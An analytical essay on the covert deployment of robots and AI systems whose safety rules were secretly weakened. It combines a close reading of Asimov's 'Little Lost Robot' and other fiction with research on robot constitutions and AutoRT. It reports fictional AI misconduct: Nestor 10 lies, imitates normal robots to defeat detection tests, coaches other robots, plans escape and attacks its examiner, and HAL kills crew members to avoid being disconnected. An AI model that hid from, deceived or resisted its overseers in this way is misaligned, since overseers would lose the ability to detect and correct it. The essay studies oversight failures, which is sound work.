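# Secretly Deployed Robots and AI Systems That Do Not Follow Their Safety Rules

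## The Three Laws, and what counts as covert deployment

Covert deployment means putting a robot or an AI system to work while hiding from the people responsible for checking it that somebody has weakened its safety rules or that it lacks an approval it needs. Typically, a safety rule slows a machine down or stops it from doing something profitable, so the people who gain from its work weaken or bypass the rule and hide this from the regulator, the auditor or their own safety staff. They then lose control of the result, and the people who might have stepped in find out late.

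The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov worked out this pattern in his robot stories of the 1940s. Investigators and researchers have since looked for it in vehicles, factories and AI companies. Asimov's stories are still a good place to start because he wrote down the rules first and then asked who would want to change them.

### Asimov's rules

The Three Laws of Robotics first appeared together in Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). In order of priority:

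1. A robot must not injure a human being, and must not let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, as long as this breaks neither the First Law nor the Second.

The order of the laws determines what a robot does when they conflict. A robot refuses a command to hurt someone because obedience ranks below human safety, but it walks into a furnace on command because its own survival ranks below obedience. The "doing nothing" half of the First Law, usually called the inaction clause, obliges a robot to step in, uninvited, whenever it believes that a person is in danger. This can be a nuisance to people doing risky work. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", somebody secretly removes the clause.

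Nearly every robot in Asimov's fiction is built with the Laws, and the public in the stories is supposed to trust robots for that reason. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the Laws as a societal expectation as much as a programmed rule. So a secret change to them makes the machine more dangerous and also makes a public promise false.

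Asimov was inconsistent about whether anyone could remove the Laws. In his early stories they are safeguards that an engineer can change. In later ones they are part of the mathematics of the robots' "positronic" brains, and one character thinks it would take a century to redo the theory. Real safety rules resemble the early version, because people add them and someone with the right access can usually remove them.

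### What real machines have instead

From here on, a safety rule means any limit that a developer builds into a machine or that an authority requires of it. It can be in hardware, software, training or law. On a factory floor, most of the rules are still physical. In its technical manual for inspectors, OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes fences, interlocked gates that stop the robot when opened, light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats. When a worker has to program a robot from inside the fence, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. Other robots share their space with people. Some slow down and stop as a person approaches, while others may touch a worker, but only with too little force to injure them.

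Many of the limits on speed, force and position are now software settings, so an overseer can't spot a missing one as easily as a missing fence. OSHA warns its inspectors that some protections are internal to the robot and that checking them means opening the safety configuration on a display. It also recommends that employers monitor checksums, short values computed from the safety settings, to learn quickly whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection.

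Researchers have coded the Three Laws directly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a small test case in which a person walks towards a dangerous spot. One program proposes places where the robot could intercept the person, a simulator predicts the outcome of each option, and a "governor" program ranks the options by Asimov's order of priority. The researchers then examined the governor's behaviour using model checking, which systematically works through the possible cases. This kind of assurance is possible because the rule is explicit and the test world is tiny.

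Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests. This training produces a learned tendency that an inspector cannot find in any single line of code. One method, Constitutional AI, has a model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces a line from Asimov to such lists and raises a lawyer's objection that even people struggle to apply plainly worded rules consistently to new situations. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a first constitution in 2023 made of short, rigid rules, some drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service. The current one favours broad values and good judgment. This change probably makes an auditor's work harder,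 because it is easier to show that a company removed a precise rule than that it shifted a model's judgment.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to robots. It defines a constitution as rules of safe behaviour in ordinary language, placed at the start of an AI model's prompt. Before the robot acts, the model receives the rules, a camera image, a description of the situation and the proposed instruction, and judges whether the instruction violates the rules. In one example, the instruction tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags a violation, gives a reason, cites the relevant rule and suggests turning the stove off first. With the best constitution tested, the model's verdicts matched human judgments 84.3% of the time. Sermanet and colleagues add that a constitution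 needs a secure system around it, because an attacker who tampers with the camera feed or the commands can make the rules useless. They sketched such a system but did not build it.

An earlier constitution was used on real robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that proposed and carried out tasks for a fleet of office robots, in about 77,000 trials over seven months. The system applied the constitution both when a language model proposed tasks and when a second step filtered them. The team set up five scenes with things the robots should leave alone, such as sharp objects and people. Without the constitution at either step, 5 of the 34 tasks that got through were safe and feasible, compared with 25 of 30 when it was used at both. In a sample from ordinary operation, the filter caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and the human operators rejected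 the other 14.

The AutoRT team added other safeguards to the written rules because, as Ahn and colleagues explain, putting rules in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them. The robots paused when the force on a joint passed a threshold, each had a physical stop button, and a person kept them in sight unless a barricade closed off the area.

Newer systems keep this layering. Parada (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, claims that the company's reasoning model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the previous generation's similar feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". "Safety-rated" here refers to standards such as IEC 61508, which grade how reliably a safety function must work. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger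 and Intervene?* (2025) treats meeting these standards as a goal that AI models have yet to reach.

### Developers, operators and overseers

The developer designs and builds the machine or model. The operator deploys it and benefits from its output. The overseer is responsible for checking compliance, and may be a regulator, an outside auditor or a safety body inside the company.

Industrial practice divides the developer's role further. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the revised international standard for industrial robots has one part for manufacturers and another for integrators, the firms that fit a robot into a working production cell. The employer who runs the cell is the operator, but OSHA notes that some employers do their own integration. Such an employer is both developer and operator. This overlap is routine at AI companies, which often use a model internally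 before releasing it, or without ever releasing it (internal deployment). If the only overseer is an internal team, that team is paid by the people who gain from the model.

### Four acts that people run together

"They bypassed the safety rules" can describe at least four different acts. The examples are all invented.

- Altering the rule in the design. A robot maker raises the force limit on one model so that it works faster, and goes on selling it under the certificate it earned with the old limit.
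- Switching the rule off in use. A warehouse manager disables a robot's speed limit for the Christmas rush and does not tell the safety officer.
- Deploying without a required approval. A hospital sends an unmodified delivery robot onto the wards while its safety committee believes that the robot is still on trial in a storeroom.
- Misreporting what is in use. A software firm tells its auditor that its customer-service assistant runs on the model the auditor tested. In fact it runs on a newer one that refuses less.

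These differences affect how each case can be detected. When a maker alters the design, every unit on the market has the same flaw, so the overseer needs to compare a unit with the approved design, not with another unit. When a manager switches a rule off, the maker may be innocent and unaware of the change. The hospital's robot would pass any technical inspection because nothing is wrong with it, but the committee doesn't know it is on the wards. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly holds that a good score on a model-safety benchmark does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The software firm's auditor may have tested the wrong model, even if the test was done well.

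One case can easily combine several of these acts. Misreporting in particular tends to come along with the others, because somebody eventually asks.

### Open changes and honest accidents

A deployment is covert only if it is kept secret from the overseer. Altering a rule, switching it off or skipping an approval may be reckless or illegal, but it is not covert if the overseer can see it. For example, AutoRT's constitution contains an altered version of the Three Laws. Ahn and colleagues deleted the inaction clause because their robots could do little and they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. They also put self-protection above obedience, on the grounds that the robots currently needed more protection from people's requests than people needed from the robots. Asimov's story features the same deletion, but the AutoRT team printed theirs in an appendix with the reasons.

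Declared exemptions are open too. Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) lists uses that the industrial-robot standard does not cover, including military, law-enforcement and medical ones. Anyone can read such an exemption, so an army that relies on it isn't hiding anything by doing so, even if the exemption is unwise.

Some machines go wrong even though nobody weakened a safety rule or hid anything. In the story "Runaround", a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch a vital material on Mercury, but there is danger at the source. Because he was so expensive, his makers had openly strengthened his Third Law, which makes him protect himself. The order pulls him in and the strengthened law pushes him back, so he runs in circles until a man deliberately walks into danger and the First Law overrides everything else. OSHA describes a case in which a service worker cleaned the reflector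 of an optical sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding, a serious fault, among the possible causes, but nothing in the account suggests concealment.

Some cases are hard to classify. An operator who does not know that a setting is wrong is not hiding anything, but it is less clear whether this holds for one who deliberately avoids finding out. If a company tells one overseer but not another, it seems fairest to call the deployment covert towards the second. Late disclosure is a matter of degree, so it helps to measure the disclosure lag, which is the time between a violation or incident and when the overseer or the public learns of it.

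### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Covert deployment is hard to study because successful cases leave no public record. Fiction can invent a case and show the motive, the cover-up and the loss of control from the inside. This helps readers understand how the parts fit together, but not how often covert deployment happens. Formal models also start from invented people, but they make their assumptions explicit. In an inspection game, for instance, an operator chooses whether to comply and an overseer chooses whether to inspect, and an analyst can work out how penalties and inspection costs should change both choices.

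Experiments test whether people, auditors and AI models behave as expected. They can isolate a cause, but usually with small stakes and in an artificial setting. Official investigations examine cases with real stakes, and investigators can sometimes demand internal documents, so these investigations are the best source on who knew what and when. But they cover only the cases that came to light. Surveys can identify some of the others, if people are willing to admit to them.

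Reports about individual companies need more care because many rest on allegations by former employees or parties to a lawsuit rather than on findings. Incident reports by AI developers can contain a lot of technical detail, but the developer often has a stake in how the incident looks. The law can establish what an overseer is entitled to see, but the other sources are needed to show whether anyone actually looks.

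## "Little Lost Robot": a secret change to the First Law

Asimov published "Little Lost Robot" in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1947 and reprinted it in his 1950 collection *I, Robot*. In the story, a government and a robot manufacturer secretly remove half of the First Law from a few robots, and then one of those robots disappears. Asimov gives every character a reason for what they do, so a reader can follow how a fairly sensible request turns into a secret that the people keeping it cannot manage.

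### Why the government wanted the change

The story takes place in 2029 at Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids where a military project is trying to build a drive for interstellar travel. The project received more than 80 percent of the previous year's public money for scientific research. It rents its robots from U.S. Robots.

People at the base sometimes have to stand briefly in a field of gamma radiation, which is safe for them for up to half an hour but destroys a robot's brain. The inaction clause of the First Law obliges an ordinary robot to help anyone who may be in danger, so the nearest robot runs in to drag the person out. The robot succeeds if the field is very weak, but work then stops until somebody clears all the robots from the area. In a slightly stronger field, the robot collapses on the way and the base loses an expensive machine.

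The staff first tried to talk the robots out of it. They explained that half an hour in the fields was safe, but the robots answered that the person might forget the time and stay for an hour. The staff then pointed out that the robots were risking their own existence on a remote chance, and gave them strict orders to stay out. Neither worked, because the First Law overrides both obedience (the Second Law) and self-protection (the Third). The robots were overcautious, but the danger was real, and the base had already had two nonfatal accidents. Major-general Kallner, who runs the project, says he could either do without robots or do something about the First Law.

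U.S. Robots then built a few brains with a shorter law: "No robot may harm a human being." Robots with these brains may not hurt people, but they don't have to rescue them.

The company agreed after the government offered it a fortune and threatened it with antirobot legislation if it refused. The government said it wanted only twelve such robots and promised to use them only at Hyper Base, take full precautions, and destroy them once the drive worked. It also insisted on secrecy. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematical director, knew about the arrangement, but Susan Calvin, its chief psychologist, did not. She holds that the company had no right to modify a robot's brain without a psychologist's approval. When she finds out, she says she would have resigned, and Bogert replies that it would have made no difference.

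The government is the operator here because it gains from the robots' work. It is also the only body in the story with the power to regulate robots, and it uses the threat of regulation to get a safety rule weakened. This leaves Calvin as the closest thing to an overseer, but she works for the company that took the money.

### How the secret works, and how it rebounds

An open exemption was politically difficult. Kallner explains that many people on Earth oppose robots, and that the government's only defence has been that every robot has an unbreakable First Law. Admitting to twelve exceptions would have destroyed that defence, so the government and the company hid them in several ways:

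- U.S. Robots stopped putting serial numbers on the whole NS-2 model (the "Nestors"), so that nobody could list the unusual ones.
- It delivered the modified robots to the base in shipments of normal ones.
- It impressed on each modified robot a very strong order never to reveal the change to unauthorised people.
- It did not build in any knowledge of "etheric physics", the invented science that the work at the base requires. People elsewhere might have wondered why a few Nestors knew the subject, so the staff at Hyper Base taught it to them after they arrived.

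General Kallner also never heard some complaints about the robots, though no one had planned to hide them. Gerald Black, a young physicist, says that the Nestors are annoying. They carry out orders, but they take their time and speak up when they think someone is wrong. His colleagues have the same trouble. None of them told Kallner, partly because they didn't want to lose the robots and partly because they weren't sure how he would take minor complaints. The complaints might not have changed anything, since a robot can be irritating without being dangerous. But the people with the early evidence depended on the robots for their work, and the general took their silence to mean that all was well.

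One morning, after Black has broken a piece of equipment and lost five days of work, a robot called Nestor 10 keeps urging him to repeat an experiment he gave up a month earlier. Black swears at it and tells it to go lose itself, and the robot takes this as an order. A cargo ship carrying 62 normal NS-2s to another destination has just arrived. When the staff count the robots on board after Nestor 10 goes missing, they find 63.

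The robot has no serial number, which helped hide it from the public but now keeps the staff from telling it apart from the other 62. It also shows no wear, because it reached the base only a month ago. The staff ask each of the 63 robots whether it has worked at Hyper Base, and each denies it. According to Bogert, nobody can cancel Black's order, because Black had the most authority over the robot and gave the order as forcefully as anyone could.

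Before she knows about the modification, Calvin asks why the base can't take any of the 63 robots, since they are all the same type. That would work if nobody had altered Nestor 10. But if the ship leaves with Nestor 10 aboard, a robot without the full First Law will be working among people who have been told that no such robot exists. Kallner halts all work on the drive and lets nobody leave the area.

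Secrecy also complicates the search. Bogert wants to analyse the robots' answers by computer, but he worries about a leak. When the labourers building the test room ask what it is for, Black tells them the visitors from Earth want to design robots that are less affected by gamma rays. He is pleased with this explanation because it is close enough to the truth to stop people asking.

### "Modified" or "removed"

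Bogert and Calvin disagree about how much danger there is. Bogert mainly argues that the company only modified the First Law. He accepts that a robot without the law would be completely unstable, and that the modification makes a robot's brain less stable than normal, but he calculates that the brain is still within safe limits. He adds that the first modified Nestors arrived nine months ago and nothing has gone wrong until now. Even the present trouble, he says, involves a fear of being found out and no danger to humans. He thinks the robot is hiding because it was ordered to, and he rather admires how well it is obeying.

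Calvin thinks a robot would resent taking orders from humans if the First Law did not restrain it, because it is stronger than they are and in some ways cleverer. A weakened law restrains that resentment less. Black insulted Nestor 10 while ordering it away, and Calvin fears that proving its superiority could come to matter more to the robot than obeying the weakened law. She is also alarmed that one of the robots lied to her after she gave it the strictest instruction to tell the truth.

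Bogert explains the lying better than Calvin does. A robot with an overriding order to stay lost has to lie when someone asks who it is, and a normal robot might well have done the same. Bogert's point about nine months without an incident is less convincing. Those months cover at most a dozen robots doing routine work, and the staff were keeping their complaints to themselves at the time. A clean record is also weak evidence of how a robot will act in a new situation, such as when an angry man tells it to disappear. Calvin's theory of resentment rests on a psychology that Asimov made up for his robots, but her next argument depends on it much less.

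### The falling weight

Bogert challenges her to name one way in which a modified robot could harm a human being. She answers with a sequence of events:

1. A robot holds a heavy weight above a person and lets go. It knows that it is strong and fast enough to snatch the weight away in time, so it does not expect to hurt anyone. The modified law allows this.
2. The weight is now falling. Gravity is moving it, and the robot is no longer doing anything to the person.
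3. The robot changes its mind and leaves the weight alone. This is a failure to act, and the modified law does not cover failures to act.
4. The weight hits the person.

The modified First Law permits each of the robot's two steps, but together they kill a person. Under the full First Law, the robot could still have let go of the weight at step 1, but it would have had to catch it at step 3.

The inaction clause therefore had two functions. It made robots rescue people from outside dangers such as radiation, which was the behaviour the base wanted to stop, and it made them prevent harm from things they had set in motion themselves. Kallner describes the change as though it affected only the outside dangers, but the company removed both functions by deleting the whole clause. Nobody in the story asks whether a narrower exception, such as letting robots ignore weak gamma fields, would have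 been enough.

Calvin's argument assumes that the robot judges each act separately, without considering how the danger arose. If the law applied to the robot's whole course of conduct, dropping a weight on someone and then not catching it would clearly count as harming them, and the modified law would forbid it. The story never tests which way Asimov's robots work. The argument also shows only what the modified law permits, not how likely a robot is to do it.

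Bogert calls the example "an awful stretch of imagination". Calvin asks him to quickly calculate how likely this whole class of behaviour is. He eventually does, but refuses to show her the calculation. He says only that it gives a very small chance of breakdown in extreme and unlikely circumstances, and that he won't supply ammunition for her demand to destroy the robots. She accuses him of protecting his chance of becoming permanent director. The only estimate of the risk at Hyper Base stays with Bogert, who has a stake in the answer. Researchers have since run experiments on whether a narrow change to an AI model spreads to the rest of its behaviour.

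### The interviews and the first two tests

Calvin begins by interviewing all 63 robots, which takes her five hours. She asks each one the same questions in the same friendly tone while a hidden machine records the answers, and she hears no difference between them. Bogert goes through the recordings, lists the odd word choices and graphs the response times, and finds only ordinary variation. He wants finer methods. Calvin objects that they couldn't act on a small irregularity in a graph, because a mistake would let the altered robot go, so she wants a difference that anyone could see.

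In the first test, a weight falls towards a man in a chair, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The robots watch from wooden cells, where photocells time how quickly each one moves forward. The test relies on the First Law compelling 62 robots to jump up while Nestor 10 is free to sit still. Bogert hopes that the first drop will take Nestor 10 by surprise, so that it starts late even if it doesn't sit still.

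The weight falls ten times, and all 63 robots jump every time, because Nestor 10 has worked out what a normal robot would do and copies it. Its reaction time does not identify it either, since a robot that chooses to move is about as fast as one that has to. The test could only have caught an altered robot that was not trying to hide.

Calvin then tries to make the pretence impossible. She has electric cables laid between the robots and the chair and tells the robots that touching the cables will kill them. (Bogert refuses to risk two million dollars' worth of robots, so a relay would cut the current.) She expects the normal robots to run forward anyway, because the First Law outranks their own survival. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anyone and no order to move, so self-protection will be its highest remaining law and will keep it in its seat, even if it wants to look normal.

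The weight falls once, and none of the robots move. Calvin questions them one at a time, and they all explain that a robot that died on the way would not save the man and could not save anyone else later. She asks one robot whether it thought of this itself. It says no, and explains that the robots were talking the night before and one of them had the idea, which sounded reasonable. It doesn't know which robot that was.

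Calvin had been right about what Nestor 10 would do, but she had assumed the other 62 robots would behave normally. Nestor 10 had spent the night with them and given them a reason to act as it would have to in the test. The reasoning was sound enough for robots under the full First Law to accept, so the test no longer distinguished Nestor 10 from the others.

### Cost, prison and a scratched lock

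At her first meeting with General Kallner, Calvin proposes a simple solution, which is to destroy all 63 robots. Bogert objects that they cost $30,000 each, or about $1.9 million in total, and that the company wouldn't like it. After the second test, she asks Kallner to house the robots separately. He says he can't find room for 63 robots all over the base, and she again demands that he destroy them.

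Both men refuse, Bogert citing his responsibility to the company's management and Kallner his to the head of the world government. Calvin threatens to resign and, if necessary, to make the whole matter public. Kallner tells her that she will go to prison at once if she says one word. Calvin understands the risk best, but the full control of the investigation that she had insisted on when she took the case evidently did not include the power to stop anything.

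Black interrupts the argument to report fresh scratches on the inner side of the lock to the robots' compartment. Calvin concludes that Nestor 10 is planning to escape, possibly with the ship. Bogert thinks she is reading a lot into a few scratches.

### Why the third test worked

Calvin stops looking for signs of the missing clause and asks whether Nestor 10 differs from the other robots in any other way. It does, because of the fourth measure of concealment. Normal NS-2s can detect radiation but can't tell one kind from another. The modified robots have learned to tell them apart at Hyper Base, from the people who taught them etheric physics.

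Bogert interviews the robots again, one by one. He tells each robot that someone will soon be in danger, that gamma rays will lie between the robot and that person, and that the rays would kill the robot instantly, so if it detects them, it may as well stay where it is. Calvin is reusing the argument that Nestor 10 spread before the second test. Each robot then goes straight to a closed stall, with no chance to talk to the others.

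Bogert suggests slipping in a few questions about the wavelengths of gamma rays. Calvin forbids this because Nestor 10 could easily claim not to know the answers and would then be on its guard. She needs it to reveal what it knows before it realises that the knowledge matters.

Susan Calvin sits in the chair herself. The weight falls, and the radiation between her and the robots is harmless infrared. The 62 normal robots detect radiation, assume it is the deadly kind and stay seated. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared and expects the others to rush forward, so it jumps up to blend in. It takes two steps before it remembers that the others can't tell infrared from deadly radiation.

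Nestor 10 was still imitating a normal robot, as it had done successfully in the first test. This time it had to remember what normal robots don't know, and for a moment it forgot. Calvin blames its vanity, because it did not like to remember that humans had taught it its special knowledge. She had also corrected the fault in the second test by keeping the robots apart. Still, the method was fragile, because Nestor 10 remembered only a fraction of a second too late, and the test could hardly have worked twice. It also relied on an accidental difference between the robots. If U.S. Robots had taught etheric physics to every Nestor, or to none, Calvin would have had no such difference to test for.

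### How the story ends

Calvin orders Nestor 10 to come to her. It approaches a step at a time, saying in broken phrases that it has been told to be lost and that nobody must find it. Then it puts an arm on her shoulder, and she falls under its weight. Black floods the area with gamma rays for five seconds, which destroys the robot and leaves her unharmed. She says afterwards that it was trying to attack her and that what remained of the First Law was still holding it back.

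This does not quite settle the dispute. Bogert could say that the shortened law held for long enough, and Calvin could reply that a supposedly harmless robot had knocked her to the ground. Nestor 10 breaks down under the pressure of an order it can no longer carry out, which is a more direct failure than the falling-weight case. Nothing like that case happens in the story.

Two weeks after the first meeting, work on the drive has started again. The ship has left with its 62 normal robots and a false official explanation for the delay. Nobody loses a job, but Kallner agrees to destroy the other modified Nestors. He says that the base will manage with normal robots or, if necessary, do without, the option he had rejected when he asked for the change.

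The disclosure lag differs for Calvin and the public. Calvin learns of the modified robots nine months after the first of them arrives, and only because the people in charge need her. The public does not learn of them in the story, but in the framing chapters of *I, Robot*, Calvin tells the story to a journalist decades later.

### The same deletion in AutoRT

AutoRT, Google DeepMind's January 2024 system for office robots, also leaves out the First Law's clause against allowing harm through inaction, but does so openly. Its first rule in full is "A robot may not injure a human being."

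Ahn and colleagues said they did not want to bias the robots towards inaction. This reason is a little puzzling, because in Asimov's story the clause makes robots do too much. They don't explain further, but perhaps they worried that a language model told to prevent all harm would refuse ordinary tasks, since a one-armed office robot can't do much to protect anyone.

Calvin's argument applies to AutoRT's first rule as it stands, since that rule would also let a robot drop a weight and not catch it. But other rules forbade the robots from doing tasks that involve humans, animals or other living things, and from lifting anything heavier than a book. People also watched the robots, usually one person for every three to five. At Hyper Base, people's safety depended almost entirely on the First Law, so removing part of it mattered far more.

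The AutoRT team tested the rules as a set. They used a prompt designed to produce dangerous suggestions and had a language model filter the results. The filter rejected 34 of 36 unsuitable tasks with the constitution in its instructions, and only 4 of 36 without it. These figures support having written rules, but the team did not test a version that kept the inaction clause, so they can't show whether deleting it was safe.

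The AutoRT paper publishes the rules its robots are given, so any reader can make all these criticisms. Calvin had to press a general for the same information after a robot had already gone missing.

### Later work on robot constitutions

The AutoRT team wrote its rules by hand, while Sermanet and colleagues had AI models generate them from images of homes and offices. A model describes how a scene could become dangerous, for example by adding a chainsaw to a tabletop, and writes a rule to prevent the harm. Software then merges thousands of these rules into a constitution, which people are supposed to review and edit before anyone uses it.

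A language model can also amend the rules automatically. It invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. Calvin took the first of these steps when she thought of the falling weight. In the paper's example, a robot surgeon refuses to perform a life-saving operation because the First Law forbids it to injure a human being. The amended law keeps the inaction clause and adds that the robot should minimise harm.

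Amending a constitution did not always improve it. Sermanet and colleagues scored each constitution by how often a model applying it agreed with human judgments. They averaged the scores from an ordinary condition and an "adversary" condition, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution. Five rounds of amendments raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. On this benchmark, however, adding sensible-looking exceptions to Asimov's Three Laws lowered their score from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and 67.7% after ten.

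The adversary condition is the closest these experiments come to an altered machine, because it corrupts the model's judgment and leaves only the written rules to rely on. With no constitution, the model agreed with people 83.6% of the time in the ordinary condition and 33.6% in the adversary condition. With the best constitution, it agreed 87.7% and 80.9% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because a model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question about whether an instruction was desirable. Still, written rules seem to help far more when the model's judgment is bad than when it is good.

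That constitution is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short book, compared with 370 for the Three Laws. A reviewer could easily overlook a missing clause in a document that long, whereas anyone who knows the First Law would notice that half of it was missing. A shorter constitution, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, scored 82.3%, only two points lower, and a person can read it in a few minutes.

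Some of these constitutions come from science fiction. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) had a language model recall situations from such stories and derive rules from them, and the best result matched human judgments 95.8% of the time. The paper cautions that this does not rule out bad actors manipulating a robot's behaviour, or a robot modifying itself. Measuring how well a model applies its rules also doesn't check whether it was given the right ones, and the lost robot at Hyper Base had been given an altered First Law.

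More recent work trains models to apply safety limits as well as testing whether they can. The project page *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes training a model to reason explicitly about the limits of a particular robot body. These limits are given in the model's system instructions, the standing text that the deployer supplies. The model writes out its reasoning, so a person can check which limits it considered. An overseer would also need to see the instructions, because a model can't reason about a limit that somebody has left out of them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds automated attacks that search for weaknesses in the robot models. The newest benchmark that Parada describes, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures among other things whether a model refuses unsafe actions and whether it asks a human to step in when it is unsure.

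## Other stories of secretly altered robots, and what fiction can show

In "Little Lost Robot", U.S. Robots weakened a safety rule by deleting half of it. This is a crude method, and anyone who can read the robot's actual rules can spot it. In other stories, people leave the published rule unchanged but change what a word in it means, keep facts from the machine, or add a secret order that outranks the rule.

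### Changing what "human" means

Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) takes place partly on Solaria, a planet whose people have disappeared and left millions of robots behind. The robots destroy several ships from other worlds that land there. The Solarians had taught their robots that only someone who speaks with a Solarian accent is human.

The robots still have the Three Laws, word for word. But when a stranger lands and starts talking, the Laws give no protection:

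1. The robot hears the wrong accent and concludes that the stranger is not a human being.
2. The First Law protects only human beings, so it doesn't stop the robot from attacking.
3. The Second Law makes robots obey only human beings, so the stranger can't order the robot to stop.
4. The Solarians do count as human, so their instructions to attack outsiders still bind the robot.

An inspector who compared the robot's Laws with the standard text would find no difference. An inspector from Solaria might also see nothing wrong in how the robot treats people. In the novel, overseer robots also tell lower-ranking robots which creatures are human, so the Solarians may have needed to alter only the overseers. An inspector who took apart an ordinary robot could then miss the change.

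An operator can sometimes do this without access to the robot's brain. In Asimov's *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, the people of Sirius have bred themselves to be uniformly tall. One of them persuades his robot that a much shorter visitor is not human, and the robot nearly kills the visitor on the Sirian's orders.

### Keeping the machine ignorant

A rule against causing harm works only if the robot can tell that harm will follow. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), also set on Solaria, the detective Elijah Baley argues that people have always quoted the First Law misleadingly, and that it really forbids a robot only from doing anything that, "to its knowledge", will harm a human being. A robot can serve someone a poisoned drink if it doesn't know about the poison. Baley adds that a clever criminal could divide a murder among several robots so that none of them recognises what it is helping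 to do.

The villain, a roboticist called Jothan Leebig, tricks robots into poisoning the planet's head of security. His much bigger plan is to put robot brains in armed spaceships. The brains would not know that ships usually have people aboard, so they could destroy a crewed ship while believing they were obeying the First Law.

Leebig's ships would not have known the secret themselves. If asked whether they would ever harm a human being, they would have said no and believed it. The modified robots at Hyper Base knew how they differed from normal ones but had strict orders not to reveal it, so in principle an investigator could have got it out of them.

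Baley exposes Leebig before he can build his fleet. Some Solarians had opposed the work, including Rikaine Delmarre, whose murder Baley is investigating. Leebig had told one of Delmarre's house robots to detach its arm and hand it to Delmarre's wife during a quarrel, and she killed him with it. The First Law did not prevent the killing. Because the robot, the only other witness, had allowed a human being to come to harm, the conflict with that law damaged its brain and ruined the best evidence of how Delmarre died.

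### A secret order that ranks higher

In Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987), the corporation OCP controls Detroit's police department and turns a murdered officer into a cyborg with four directives. Three are to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. The fourth is classified. RoboCop learns what it does when he tries to arrest Dick Jones, an OCP executive who has had a colleague murdered, and it shuts him down. The company included the directive to stop him from acting against its executives.

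RoboCop's successful record on the streets doesn't reveal the fourth directive, because it has no effect until he tries to arrest an OCP executive. A test would have exposed it only if somebody had thought to make him arrest one. It would have been much easier for anyone who knew that a classified directive existed to demand to read it. The secret directive also backfires on OCP when Jones takes the company's chairman hostage, because RoboCop can't intervene until the chairman fires Jones, who then no longer counts as an executive.

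HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), also has a secret order, but this one conflicts with its ordinary work. The film leaves HAL's motives ambiguous. In the novel, HAL is generally supposed to relay information accurately, but its orders for this mission require it to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and Poole, the two astronauts who are awake. HAL reasons that if the crew were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them.

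In the film, the astronauts think HAL has wrongly reported a fault in an antenna, and they discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills Poole and cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation. Bowman gets back into the ship and shuts HAL down. He learns the mission's purpose only then, from a recorded message. The sequels differ on who was responsible for the order. In the 1982 novel *2010*, it was Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, but in the 1984 film it was the White House, and Floyd was not to blame.

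OCP's directive has a clear trigger and priority, so it works as the company intended until an executive attacks the chairman. The people who gave HAL its secret order apparently never worked out what it should do if keeping the secret conflicted with giving accurate information. They couldn't ask the crew to watch for odd behaviour without explaining why, so the two people best placed to notice a problem knew the least about its cause.

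### An unapproved brain

Asimov's 1986 short story "Robot Dreams" involves none of these methods. Without consulting her colleagues, Linda Rash, a new employee at U.S. Robots, gives a robot called Elvex a brain with a fractal design that imitates patterns in the human brain. Nobody changes the Three Laws, but Elvex begins to dream.

Rash reports this to Susan Calvin, who questions the robot, Elvex. In the dream, robots all over the Earth and in space are exhausted from work, and the only law left is that a robot must protect its own existence. A man appears and demands that his people be set free. Calvin asks who the man was, and when Elvex says that he himself was the man, she immediately destroys him.

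Elvex has harmed nobody, and a dream is weak evidence of what he would do awake. Calvin also recognises that Rash's unauthorised experiment has revealed a hidden layer of robot psychology, yet she destroys the only example of it. She can act at once because Rash has told her about the design and there is only one robot to deal with, neither of which was true at Hyper Base.

### Who loses control

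HAL is the only one of these machines that clearly turns on the people relying on it. The robots of Solaria do what their makers wanted, and RoboCop's fourth directive mostly works as intended. In those two stories, the people who lose control are mainly outsiders, who believed the published rules protected them. Leebig never gets his ships, and Calvin stops Elvex before he acts.

In "Little Lost Robot", the people who keep the secret can't manage the robot either, but that is only one possible outcome. An overseer also has reason to worry about an altered machine that works perfectly for its operator. Such a machine may be harder to discover, because the operator has no breakdown to explain and no reason to call in someone like Calvin.

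### What a story can establish

A story can refute a general claim. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its robots must be safe because nobody has changed the wording of their rules. One coherent story in which a robot kills someone without any change to that wording shows that the argument is invalid, even if nothing like it has ever happened. The example of the Solarian robots, which identify humans by their accent, needs very little invented science, since any machine that has to recognise people before it protects them depends on how somebody defined a person. "Robot Dreams" is weaker in this respect because the danger comes from a brain whose properties Asimov made up.

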